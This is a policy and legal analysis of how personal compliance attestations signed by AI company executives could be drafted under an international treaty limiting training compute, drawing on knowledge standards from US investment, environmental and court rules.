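# Personal attestations under an AI treaty: drafting them so that a signer cannot rely on not knowing

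## What a personal attestation would do in an AI agreement

A personal attestation is a statement, signed by a named senior person, that an organisation has met specified obligations over a specified period. The signer is personally accountable for the statement. Chief executives of companies listed in the United States already sign such statements about their companies' accounts. An international agreement limiting AI development could require something similar of the people who run AI companies. For example, the chief executive would sign a statement every quarter that the company had trained no model larger than the agreement allows.

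Lawyers often put a knowledge qualifier near the start of a personal attestation, a phrase such as "to the best of my knowledge", which limits the statement to what the signer knows. The phrase is reasonable, because nobody at the top of a large company can see everything that goes on in it. But it also allows a signer who never asked about violations to sign truthfully while one is under way.

### The limits an agreement might set

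No agreement of this kind is in force. One detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop work towards AI far more capable than people. They concede that the political will is missing and describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

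The draft restricts some kinds of research, but its firmest rules concern the size of training runs, the long computations in which a developer creates or modifies a model. A run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its computers perform.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
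| Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban, if the run modifies an existing model | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any training run | 1.2 days | 12 days |

The times follow from Scher and colleagues' estimates for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, working at half its peak speed. The times are short because the ban starts at a low threshold. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Scher and colleagues chose that figure partly to allow for better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing.

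Their definition of a training run covers any process that optimises a model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A computation that does this counts as a training run whatever someone calls it in a log.

### How a verifier would check

The verifier is the international body or foreign state that checks compliance. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, this is chiefly a Coalition Technical Body, while the United States and China each run a parallel effort. Checking begins with the chips, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Clusters below that size matter less because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments submit a register of the larger clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

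The methods for checking what the chips are doing include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. The operator of a cluster may also have to declare its workloads, and the Technical Body may rerun some of them to check the declarations. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve in writing any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts.

Scher and colleagues also rely on people. They would have officials interview researchers and place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, and they would protect whistleblowers, with asylum if necessary. They list falsified declarations among the things a whistleblower might report.

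*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, describes three verification methods: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. All three depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. The developers' own papers name 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini.

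In their whistleblower programme, the company regularly sends relevant employees to a building that the verifier secures. Every visit lasts the same amount of time, so that nobody who has something to report stands out. Inside, the employee uses a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about his or her own work. Representatives of the company and the verifier are present, but neither can see the screen. The verifier also takes a cryptographic hash of the file, a digital fingerprint, to confirm that the employee read the same declaration the company filed elsewhere. An employee who finds the declaration wrong can then report that in private.

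Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail, because a state might confine the violation to a few loyal people and automation may reduce the number of staff who would know. Their analysis also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a run that breaks the 10²⁴ limit can be much smaller. On 10,000 chips, such a run takes little more than a day and uses about 1.3 per cent of what those chips could do in a 90-day quarter.

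Technical monitoring also has trouble at this scale. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could bypass both the security features inside chips and the devices attached to them until research has advanced considerably. They write that even at their best, the attached devices suit cases where a small undeclared share of computing is not a major concern. Scher and colleagues' limit is so low that a small share is enough to violate it.

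### Where a signature would fit

The draft agreement contains no signed personal attestation. It places duties on states, as treaties normally do, and treaties reach individuals mainly through national law. Governments supply the chip register, and cluster operators supply the workload declarations, which no named officer vouches for. The three personnel-based methods that Baker and colleagues describe don't include a signed statement either. The closest relies on an employee to check the declarations, but that employee answers confidentially and is lower in the organization, whereas an attestation is a formal statement from someone at the top. Someone may have proposed such a signature elsewhere, but these two documents show that serious work on verification can be well developed without considering it.

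A personal attestation would most naturally be added to the workload declarations. The operator would still declare what its chips did, and each quarter the chief executive would sign a statement that the declarations were complete and that no run had exceeded the limit. The signing could follow the chip register's 90-day cycle.

A personal attestation would give the verifier a person to go to. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify the matter. That leaves little time to find out who in a company of several thousand people was responsible for a particular job on a particular set of chips.

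More importantly, an attestation could oblige someone inside the company to look for runs above the limits before signing. Scher and colleagues include a duty of self-reporting, under which a state that discovers such a run must report it and halt it. A government that has not looked has nothing to report, and cannot breach that paragraph until it finds out. A carelessly worded attestation would leave the same gap for the person signing it.

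A personal attestation would be most useful in the years before monitoring technology matures and in companies where the wrongdoing happens below the top leadership. If the whole leadership takes part in a violation, the chief executive will simply sign a lie. If inspectors can reliably rerun every workload, the signature adds little to what they already know.

### Whose signature AI law requires now

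So far, legislators have mainly sought signatures from outside auditors. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, but sets no general ceiling on training. A developer is large if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

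Each year such a developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its framework, and the lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether the framework is adequate and reports at least every six months. The organisation's lead partner certifies that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information", and that the organisation was qualified and had no conflict of interest.

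That certificate has no knowledge qualifier, so an outsider working from whatever the company has opened up vouches outright for the report's accuracy, while the provisions on reporting, audit and verification require no signature from anyone who runs the company. The bill does address individual responsibility, but only by requiring the annual audit to assess how the developer designates and empowers the senior people in charge of its framework.

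Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer that publishes a report on a new model may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in it or knowingly convey a false impression. The ban on false impressions covers statements that mislead even though every word is true, but the bill exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. When a very large developer publishes a report responding to its verifier's findings, any material misrepresentation or omission in it is a violation, and the bill does not say that the developer must have known. In both cases the penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and the developer pays it as a company.

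The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the bill, then awaiting signature, as requiring independent audits of large developers without a licensing system for the auditors. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to inform employees of their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. Penalties could reach $3 million for repeated violations. The comparison mentions no certification by a company officer, but a summary could easily omit such a requirement.

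An agreement that limits training could borrow the audit provisions from these bills, but the certificates would have to change, because an auditor under the federal bill certifies how well a company followed its own plan, while a verifier would want to know whether a particular training run took place.

### The weak clause

Suppose that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is in force, and that a company's lawyers put this in front of the chief executive:

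> To the best of my knowledge, the company conducted no training run above the limit this quarter.

Everything after the comma is an outcome statement, one about whether something did or did not happen. The lawyers could instead have written a process statement, one about whether controls exist, whether staff followed them or whether somebody tested them. The outcome statement is short and clear, and would be useful to a verifier. The problem is that the opening words, on their most natural reading, refer to actual knowledge, meaning what the signer is in fact aware of.

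The company has 10,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100. Its chief executive is the signer. The 60 unit heads below the chief executive are sub-certifiers, who each sign a statement about their own unit for the signer to rely on. The company also keeps a compute ledger, a record of which chips ran which jobs, when and for whom.

During the quarter the company carries out a training run above the limit. The ledger lists it as hardware testing. Two of the 60 unit heads know what it really was. The chief executive does not know and has not asked.

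So the weak clause is true when the chief executive signs it. A prosecutor who alleged a false statement would have to prove an awareness that did not exist. The chief executive's ignorance is also believable, because total chip use over the quarter would look much the same with or without the run, and a company with 10,000 chips has good reason to test hardware.

The same facts fit a less innocent chief executive, who noticed that testing had taken a surprising amount of time and avoided finding out why. This is deliberate ignorance, which means avoiding a fact one suspects in order to deny knowing it. The weak clause, read literally, also protects this executive, because a suspicion that nobody follows up may never become knowledge.

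A stricter legal standard is constructive knowledge, also called reason to know, which treats signers as knowing whatever a proper inquiry would have revealed. Much would depend here on what counts as a proper inquiry. A chief executive who sent all 60 unit heads a one-line question might get 60 reassuring answers, two of them false. Someone who compared the ledger with the engineers' records of the supposed hardware test might have found the run in an afternoon.

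The lawyers could also delete the qualifier. The chief executive would then be guaranteeing the conduct of 60 units, including whatever two of their heads had decided to hide, and a careful person might well refuse to sign that. The weak clause does not offer the middle option of a disclosed exception, in which the signer lists a known or suspected breach, or a part of the company that the inquiry did not reach. It also does not require an evidence file, which is the retained record of what the signer asked, read and was told before signing. If an inspector discovered the run a year later and asked what the chief executive had done to find out about it, the signature might be the only document available.

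## Defining what the signer is taken to know

A chief executive who signs the weak clause is better off not asking questions. Simple arithmetic shows how strong that incentive is and what kind of penalty would remove it. Both affect how an agreement should define knowledge.

### What it costs to ask

Let c be the burden of an inquiry in time and disruption, p the chance that the company is hiding a breach, and D the harm to the signer from finding one. D can be large, because a chief executive who discovers a prohibited run must stop and report it, and may lose the job as a result. The signer's average loss from asking is c + pD. Under an actual-knowledge qualifier, the loss from not asking is zero, because the attestation stays true.

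Now suppose that the agreement requires an inquiry. The verifier catches a missing one with probability a, and the signer then pays a penalty F. Not asking now costs aF on average, so the signer asks when

aF > c + pD

As an illustration, suppose c is 1, p is 0.05, D is 100 and a is 0.2, with amounts measured in units of the cost of one inquiry. Asking then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, so the penalty F must exceed 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30. Five of the six units come from the risk of finding something. Making the inquiry free would therefore lower the necessary penalty only from 30 to 25, while reducing D, for example through leniency for prompt disclosure, could lower it much further.

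The model assumes a signer who weighs only average costs, with no conscience and no special fear of large losses. It also assumes that an inquiry always finds any breach, that the signer then admits it, and that a breach nobody asks about never hurts the signer. It treats p as a fixed number, although in practice some signers have much more reason for suspicion than others.

That last assumption matters most. The table varies p and compares a penalty that applies whenever the signer failed to ask with one that applies only if there was also a breach to find. Under the second, the average penalty for not asking is paF, where a is the chance that the verifier uncovers both the breach and the failure to ask.

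| Chance of a hidden breach, as the signer sees it | Average cost of asking | Minimum penalty, if it applies to every missing inquiry | Minimum penalty, if it applies only where a breach existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 6 | 30 | 600 |
| 25% | 26 | 130 | 520 |
| 50% | 51 | 255 | 510 |

A penalty for failing to inquire, whether or not a breach occurred, works best on signers who have little to fear from asking. A penalty of 30 persuades a signer who sees a 5 per cent risk of a breach to inquire, but not one who thinks a breach is as likely as not. A penalty that applies only if there is a breach has to be far larger, but it remains effective as suspicion grows.

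An agreement could use both penalties. With these numbers, a penalty just above 5 for any missing inquiry, plus a further 500 where a breach existed, would make the signer better off inquiring at every level of suspicion. The small penalty offsets the cost of the inquiry (c ÷ a = 5), and the large one offsets the cost of finding something (D ÷ a = 500).

The last column also answers the objection that executives already have good reason to ask because scandals come out. If a breach had one chance in five of surfacing, a signer who put the risk of a breach at 5 per cent would need to expect more than 600 of damage from the scandal for asking to be worthwhile. That is six times the damage from finding the breach now. Some chief executives would expect that much, but others would expect to have left before the scandal broke.

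A signer may also choose an inquiry that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose an email to the 60 unit heads costs 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a breach. Its average cost to the signer is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.6, a tenth of the cost of a real search. If the agreement requires only "an inquiry", the signer will send the email.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

The model describes a calculating signer, but laboratory experiments suggest that many people avoid information even when looking costs nothing and nobody would punish them for what they found.

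*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports an experiment in which one person divided money with an anonymous partner. In the basic version, the chooser could take $6 and leave the partner $1, or split the money so that each got $5. The equal split was the choice of 74 per cent of choosers.

In another version, the chooser still received $6 or $5 but did not know the partner's payoffs. These were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, so that taking $6 left the partner with $5. The chooser could find out which by clicking on the screen, at no charge. Of the 32 people who chose in this version, 44 per cent did not click. Where the payoffs were those of the basic version, only 38 per cent of choosers ended up with the equal split.

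That last figure comes from only sixteen people, and later work found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. About 40 per cent avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could choose whether to look than when the experimenter told them. In the original experiment, the difference was 36 points.

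Vu and colleagues also found that people who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than people who received the information automatically. Part of the pattern therefore arises because more considerate people are more likely to ask. The rest fits people using ignorance as an excuse to behave selfishly without thinking of themselves as selfish.

Chief executives might avoid asking about training runs at a higher or lower rate than the 40 per cent found in the experiments. The participants played for a few dollars, mostly anonymously, and had no professional duty to know anything. A chief executive has a board, lawyers and subordinates who may remember what he or she declined to look at, which should make avoidance less common. But an executive also has much more to lose by finding out, and in a large company not asking looks like ordinary delegation. The experiments cannot show which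 effect is larger.

The comparison between offering information and supplying it carries over better. If the verifier or the company's own staff put the relevant facts in front of the signer, the signer cannot avoid them by not asking. A penalty for failing to ask is second best, for use when nobody else will volunteer the facts.

### Five definitions compared

Suppose the same hidden run takes place under three different chief executives. The first never suspected anything and never asked. The second noticed how much time had gone to hardware testing and avoided finding out why. The third made a proper inquiry, but the two unit heads who knew about the run lied convincingly. Each signs a statement that no run exceeded the limit. Whether the statement counts as false depends on how the agreement qualifies it.

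| Qualifier | Never suspected, never asked | Noticed the testing, avoided asking | Inquired properly, heard lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False | False | False |
| Actual knowledge | True | True | True |
| Awareness of a high probability | True | False if the signs were strong enough | True |
| Reason to know | False | False | True |
| Knowledge of named colleagues | False if a guilty unit head is on the list | False if a guilty unit head is on the list | False if a guilty unit head is on the list |

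If the attestation has no knowledge qualifier, the signer is answerable for every breach the verifier can prove. That is unfair to an executive who did everything right, because it gives no credit for the inquiry they made.

Under an actual-knowledge qualifier, an executive is liable only if he or she knew the statement was false and signed anyway, and only if someone can prove it. This is fair to signers, but it harms the states that rely on the statement. It also harms companies whose executives do ask about the facts, because those companies bear costs that their rivals avoid by not asking.

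The law usually treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it if they were aware of a high probability that it existed. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for US state criminal law, applies this rule unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which requires that the person believe the fact is highly probable and also take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

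Under either test, the executive who noticed a surprising amount of hardware testing might escape liability, because the testing is a reason to be curious but may not make a prohibited run highly probable. The standard also doesn't cover a chief executive whose staff hide every warning sign. Without the exception for honest belief, it can be unfair to someone who saw the signs and sincerely accepted an innocent explanation.

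A "reason to know" standard covers the two executives who failed to ask, but not the one who asked properly. Of the five standards, it comes closest to what a verifier needs. Its weakness is that a tribunal could easily blame a signer for missing something that only looks obvious in hindsight. Once inspectors have found the run, comparing one ledger entry with one set of engineers' records looks easy, but the chief executive had a whole quarter of entries and no particular reason to check that one. The False Claims Act, the American law on fraud against the government, takes a middle position, covering reckless disregard of the truth but not ordinary carelessness.

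Contracts for the sale of companies often take the remaining approach and define the seller's knowledge as the knowledge of a list of named people. This stops a company from protecting itself by keeping its chief executive uninformed, provided that the right people are on the list. But whoever writes the list may leave off those who know most. In the running example, a list of the chief executive's five closest colleagues would not include anyone who knew about the run. A list of all 60 unit heads would include the people who deceived the chief executive, and their knowledge would make the executive's statement false.

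### The American rule on investment in Chinese AI

*Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024) (31 CFR Part 850, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies) combines three of these standards in a field close to the proposed agreement. Since January 2025, it has required American investors to notify the Treasury of some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies, and has prohibited others. Investors must notify the Treasury if the Chinese company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rule prohibits the investment above 10²⁵ operations, or above 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. It also covers smaller systems for certain military, surveillance and other uses.

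Most of these obligations apply only if the investor knows the relevant facts about the Chinese company. An investor who never asked how large its models were could therefore claim to be outside the rule, much like the chief executive who never asked about the hardware test. Section 850.216 closes off that claim by defining knowledge as any one of the following:

- actual knowledge that a fact exists or is substantially certain to occur;
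- awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur;
- reason to know that it exists.

Section 850.104 then explains reason to know. The Treasury looks at what the investor knew or could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and may treat an investor who made no such inquiry as having had reason to know. It considers seven factors, among others:

1. the questions the investor asked the target company or another party to the deal;
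2. the contractual assurances the investor obtained or tried to obtain;
3. the investor's efforts to obtain and consider non-public information;
4. the public information, the efforts to consider it, and whether it fits with what else the investor had;
5. whether the investor purposefully avoided learning or seeking information;
6. warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to give assurances;
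7. the use of public and commercial databases.

No single factor is decisive, because the assessment covers all the relevant circumstances together.

Investors wanted something more predictable. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the final rule and the department's replies to comments, records requests for a safe harbour, meaning guaranteed protection for anyone who took specified steps. The department declined to create one or to prescribe the steps, because transactions differ too much. One commenter proposed that it judge investors only on information they already possessed. The department replied that this "could incentivize purposeful blindness", which is also the problem in the model.

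The U.S. Department of the Treasury does not require investors to obtain all public information, and it will take account of obstacles to research in China. If an investor makes a reasonable and diligent inquiry and still does not learn the crucial fact, the knowledge requirement is not met. In its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the department warns that an investor who skips the inquiry may be responsible for whatever it would have revealed.

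This leaves investors to decide how much inquiry is enough. *Treasury Adopts The "High Probability" Standard In Final Rule* (2024), a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, complains that the high-probability test "is not scientific" and will force financial institutions to develop methods for making and defending subjective judgements about risk. It adds that where there are red flags, contractual assurances will be necessary but probably not sufficient. Similarly, in an AI company, sixty signed statements from unit heads would not excuse a chief executive who had noticed that the ledger looked odd.

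The standard would be more demanding for that chief executive than for investors. An investor has to ask a Chinese company for information and may get nothing. A chief executive can order staff to open the ledger, so a reasonable inquiry could uncover many more facts, and the excuse that information was unavailable is much weaker. A list of minimum steps, which investors were refused, would be fairer for signers under an AI agreement because AI developers resemble one another more than investment deals do.

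When the investor is a company, the rule's definition of knowledge does not identify whose knowledge counts as the company's. An earlier draft of the seven factors mentioned the investor's legal counsel. The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed the references after a commenter objected that they would wrongly attribute knowledge to the investor, but it noted that lawyers may still carry out the inquiry on the investor's behalf.

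The department proposed a successor, Part 851, on 22 October 2026. The law firm Dechert reports in *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) that the proposal would largely keep the knowledge standard and make clear that a foreign subsidiary's own knowledge matters when its American parent has to notify an investment. It would also remove the compute thresholds and prohibit covered investments in the development of any AI system, under the new label "super intelligence". Another firm, A&O Shearman, reports in *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) that the final rule is due by 13 March 2027 and that Part 850 applies until the new rule takes effect.

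One of the changes would suit an AI agreement well. When judging an investor's inquiry, the department would consider whether the investor had taken account of information the department had provided. A verifier could do the same. If inspectors noticed unusual power use during the supposed hardware test and wrote to the chief executive about it, the chief executive could no longer sign without knowing about it. This would work even on a signer undeterred by the threat of a penalty, and the verifier could prove what it had sent. The drawback is that the letter might reveal how the verifier had found out.

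There is little evidence yet of how the American standard works in practice. A&O Shearman counts about 100 notifications since the rule took effect. An American company received the first civil penalty, $200,000, for failing to notify the Treasury of a $92,478 investment it had made in a Chinese AI company through its Chinese subsidiary (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions*, 2026). The fine was a little over twice the investment. Whether that is enough to make investors ask questions depends on the chance of detection, and nobody knows how many investments went unreported.

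### The certificate that still refers to "best knowledge"

When an investor files a notification, the chief executive or another authorised officer must certify it. Section 850.203, in the text that AGORA reproduces, requires the officer to certify that the notification fully complies with the regulations and that, "to the best knowledge of the person filing", nothing material in it is wrong or missing. This knowledge qualifier applies only to accuracy and completeness. The "person filing" will often be the investing company, not the officer who signs.

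The official form is looser than the rule, which defines knowledge carefully. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Template for certification*, the officer certifies both statements "to the best of my knowledge and belief". That phrase qualifies the statement of compliance with the regulations as well, and only the officer's own knowledge counts.

The definition can reasonably be read as fixing the certificate anyway. It applies to variants of the word "knowledge", and "best knowledge" looks like one. Where the drafters meant only actual knowledge, they wrote "actual knowledge", as they did for facts that an investor discovers after a deal has closed. On this reading, an officer who had reason to know that the notification was wrong could not truthfully certify it.

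The argument on the other side is at least as strong. Section 850.104 describes an inquiry into the investment target at the time of the transaction, not a check of a form weeks later. The template also adds "belief", which the rule does not define. Most importantly, the officer signs under the federal false statements statute, which punishes people who act "knowingly and willfully", and a definition in a Treasury regulation does not change what a prosecutor must prove under that statute. Some American courts have read "to the best of my knowledge" as implying an inquiry, but that is a weak basis for drafting.

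The definition therefore probably helps in a civil case but does little in a criminal one. It may not even be necessary in a civil case, because Section 850.603 makes any materially false or misleading statement to the Treasury, or any omission of a material fact, a violation and does not mention knowledge.

The certificate has a larger gap that better wording would not close, because only investors who file a notification sign one. An investor who never asked what the Chinese company was training would see no reason to file and so would certify nothing. The reason-to-know standard has to deter that investor without a signed certificate. A quarterly attestation would avoid this problem because every company would have to sign, whether or not it believed it had something to report.

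The rule also returns to a narrower standard once the deal has closed. An investor who then acquires actual knowledge that the rule covered the transaction must notify the Treasury within 30 days, but has no comparable duty to keep investigating. Likewise, anyone who has certified something must correct a material error within 30 days of learning about it, so after signing, a person can again benefit from not knowing.

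An investor that files a late notification must explain why it did not know the fact earlier and describe the inquiries it made before the deal, and the Treasury can still conclude that it knew all along. An AI agreement could copy this rule for corrections to past attestations. It would be better, though, to start the 30 days when the signer becomes aware of a high probability of error, so that a signer cannot postpone the duty by leaving a worrying message unread. Requiring signers to keep reinvestigating every past quarter would be excessive.

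### Why a treaty needs its own definition

If the agreement simply says "knowledge", national courts will define it under their own law. American courts would start from the doctrines on deliberate ignorance. German criminal law generally treats people as acting intentionally if they recognise a real possibility and accept it, but some offences require them to know for certain. Chinese criminal law often uses a phrase meaning "clearly knows". In a 2000 interpretation on buying illegally felled timber, the Supreme People's Court defined that phrase as "knows or should know".

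Without a common definition of what a signer is taken to know, an American and a Chinese chief executive could sign translations of the same sentence and take on different duties. Each government could also suspect the other's courts of reading the words leniently.

States can agree on their own definition of knowledge, as they did in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. This definition does not include having reason to know. In 2009, a chamber of the Court in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba read the article as excluding people who had only foreseen a risk and accepted it. If an AI agreement borrowed this definition, all three chief executives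 in the comparison could sign truthfully.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute departs from Article 30 for people in charge of others. A military commander may be responsible for crimes by subordinates if he or she "should have known" about them in the circumstances. A civilian superior may be responsible only if he or she knew about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A chief executive is closer to a civilian superior, and the civilian test would cover one who ignored a clear warning but not one who received none.

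Neither the United States nor China is a party to the statute, and its penalties are for genocide, war crimes and offences of similar gravity. A narrow definition of knowledge makes sense when a conviction may bring decades in prison, but a broader one is enough for a fine or a ban from office for signing without looking. The American investment rule is also moving toward lighter penalties, since the proposed Part 851 contemplates only civil ones, as the National Law Review reports in *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An agreement can therefore require only reason to know for civil penalties and reserve imprisonment for signers who knew of a breach or were aware that one was highly probable.

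The definition can also separate the signer's knowledge from the company's. It is fair to attribute the unit heads' knowledge to the company, because the company chose them and gave them their authority, but unfair to attribute it to a chief executive they deceived.

### A draft definition

The following wording is new and does not come from any existing treaty or statute. It replaces "to the best of my knowledge" with a plainer statement, because "best" adds nothing once the agreement defines knowledge.

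> The signer states, "I know of no training run above the limit this quarter, and I made a reasonable and diligent inquiry before signing." A signer knows a fact if he or she (a) is aware of it, (b) is aware of a high probability that it exists and does not honestly believe otherwise, or (c) would have learned of it through a reasonable and diligent inquiry before signing. A signer is aware of whatever the verifier has told him or her in writing. The company knows whatever the signer or any sub-certifier knows. Signing without a reasonable and diligent inquiry breaches this article even if no run exceeded the limit. Criminal penalties apply only under (a) and (b). These definitions apply in place of national rules on knowledge.

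In the company with 10,000 chips, the chief executive who never asked has signed two false statements, because there was no inquiry and a reasonable one would probably have uncovered the training run. The executive who noticed the testing time is in the same position and may also face prosecution under (b) if the signs were strong enough. An executive who searched properly and was told only lies has signed truthfully, but the company is still liable because two of its unit heads knew. Cases in between depend on what a tribunal would accept as a reasonable and diligent inquiry in a company with 60 units and a ledger that records a training run as hardware testing.

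## Inquiry steps the signer must carry out

If the law will judge signers on whether they made a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", they need to know beforehand what that involves. One solution is to have the chief executive sign a statement that says "I did the following, and this is what I found" instead of "I know of no breach". An investigator can check this statement by asking the people the chief executive claims to have questioned.

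American law already imposes duties of inquiry on polluters, litigants and government contractors. These duties differ mainly in how much they leave to the signer's judgment.

### Water permits: asking the people who run the system

Companies that discharge pollutants into American waters need a permit and must report what they release. *Signatories to permit applications and reports* (40 CFR 122.22(d)), in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the certificate for those reports. The signer certifies that the company has a system designed to ensure that qualified staff gather and evaluate the information properly. The signer also certifies, "based on my inquiry" of the people who manage that system or gathered the information, that the report is true, accurate and complete.

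The second statement still contains the words "to the best of my knowledge and belief", but a signer who asked nobody has certified something false, even if every measurement in the report is correct.

The weakness is that the signer may choose whether to ask the system's managers or the people who gathered the data, and what to ask them. In the running example, the chief executive could ask the manager of the compute ledger whether the ledger works properly. The manager would honestly answer yes, because the ledger recorded the job as the unit described it.

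J. J. Keller's *Monitoring requirements* reproduces a related certificate that is closer to a quarterly attestation about training runs. With the authority's permission, a company may certify, after a similar inquiry, that nobody has dumped concentrated toxic organics into the wastewater since the last report. The company then does not have to monitor for those chemicals. An AI agreement should not let an attestation replace monitoring, because the people answering the signer's questions may be the ones hiding a breach.

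### Rule 11: an inquiry that fits the circumstances

Under Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, lawyers who file papers in American federal courts certify that their factual claims have support to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The inquiry requirement dates from 1983, when the committee revising the rule concluded that the earlier version had not deterred abuse.

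The committee's notes explain that what is reasonable may depend on how much time the signer had and whether they had to rely on a client or another lawyer. Courts should avoid hindsight and ask what it was reasonable to believe at the time of signing. Since 1993, litigants have also risked penalties for continuing to press a claim after learning that it has no merit. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give them 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper.

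The Supreme Court case *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) shows how little effort a reasonable inquiry may take. Business Guides published trade directories and planted false entries to catch copying. It accused a competitor of copying ten of these entries, and its president signed the request for an emergency court order. Shortly before the hearing, the judge's law clerk asked what was wrong with each entry, and the company withdrew three of the ten claims. The clerk then spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries were accurate.

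The company had made an honest mistake. An employee had compiled the list of supposed errors by comparing the directory with questionnaires, which she assumed were correct. The courts penalised the company anyway, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four that good faith was no defence to a failure to inquire. It described the signer's responsibility as personal and said it could not be delegated. The current rule covers only lawyers and parties who have no lawyer, so a company president in the same position today would not make the certification.

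The magistrate who investigated did not blame the company's lawyers for the original request, because they believed it was urgent and relied on a sophisticated client. He did blame them for not checking the remaining claims once three had collapsed after a few minutes' work. The same approach makes sense for an AI agreement, where a chief executive can reasonably rely on colleagues until something suggests their answers are wrong.

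### Section 889: an inquiry without an audit

Section 889 of a 2018 defence law bars American agencies from contracting with companies that use certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese manufacturers. Contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" before stating whether they use it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021) defines this as an inquiry designed to uncover "any information in the entity's possession" about who made or provided the equipment. The definition excludes any need for an internal or third-party audit.

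The duty is this light partly because it affects so many companies. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), which introduced the definition, counted 387,967 registered vendors, about three-quarters of them small. It estimated that just reading the new requirements would cost them $813 million in the first year. An agreement on AI training would apply to far fewer companies, most of them much richer, so cost is a weaker reason to rule out audits.

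For an AI developer, "information in the entity's possession" would cover a great deal, because the developer holds both the ledger and the engineers' records. But because audits are excluded, a chief executive who read "hardware testing" in the ledger could argue that comparing the entry with the engineers' records would have been an audit, and so was not required.

### A sequence for an AI developer

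The sequence proposed here follows the water certificate in naming respondents and Rule 11 in imposing a duty to react to warning signs. It does not exclude audits.

| Step | When | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Put fixed questions to named role-holders | Last two weeks of the quarter | Compliance staff, but the signer questions the most important people in person |
| Follow up every warning sign | As soon as it appears | Anyone competent from outside the unit, but the signer decides whether the explanation is adequate |
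| Interview some staff without their managers | During the quarter | Interviewers from outside the unit |
| Record refusals and non-answers | Throughout | Whoever asked the question, but the signer reads the full list |
| Repeat the key questions | After the quarter ends, within two days before signing | The signer only |

**Fixed questions.** The fixed questions should ask for facts. A unit head who is asked "Did your unit comply?" may answer yes after privately deciding that a job was really a test. "Did any job above 10²² FLOP change a model's parameters?" is harder to evade. The agreement should list the posts whose holders must answer, including all 60 unit heads and whoever controls the chips, the training software and purchases of outside computing.

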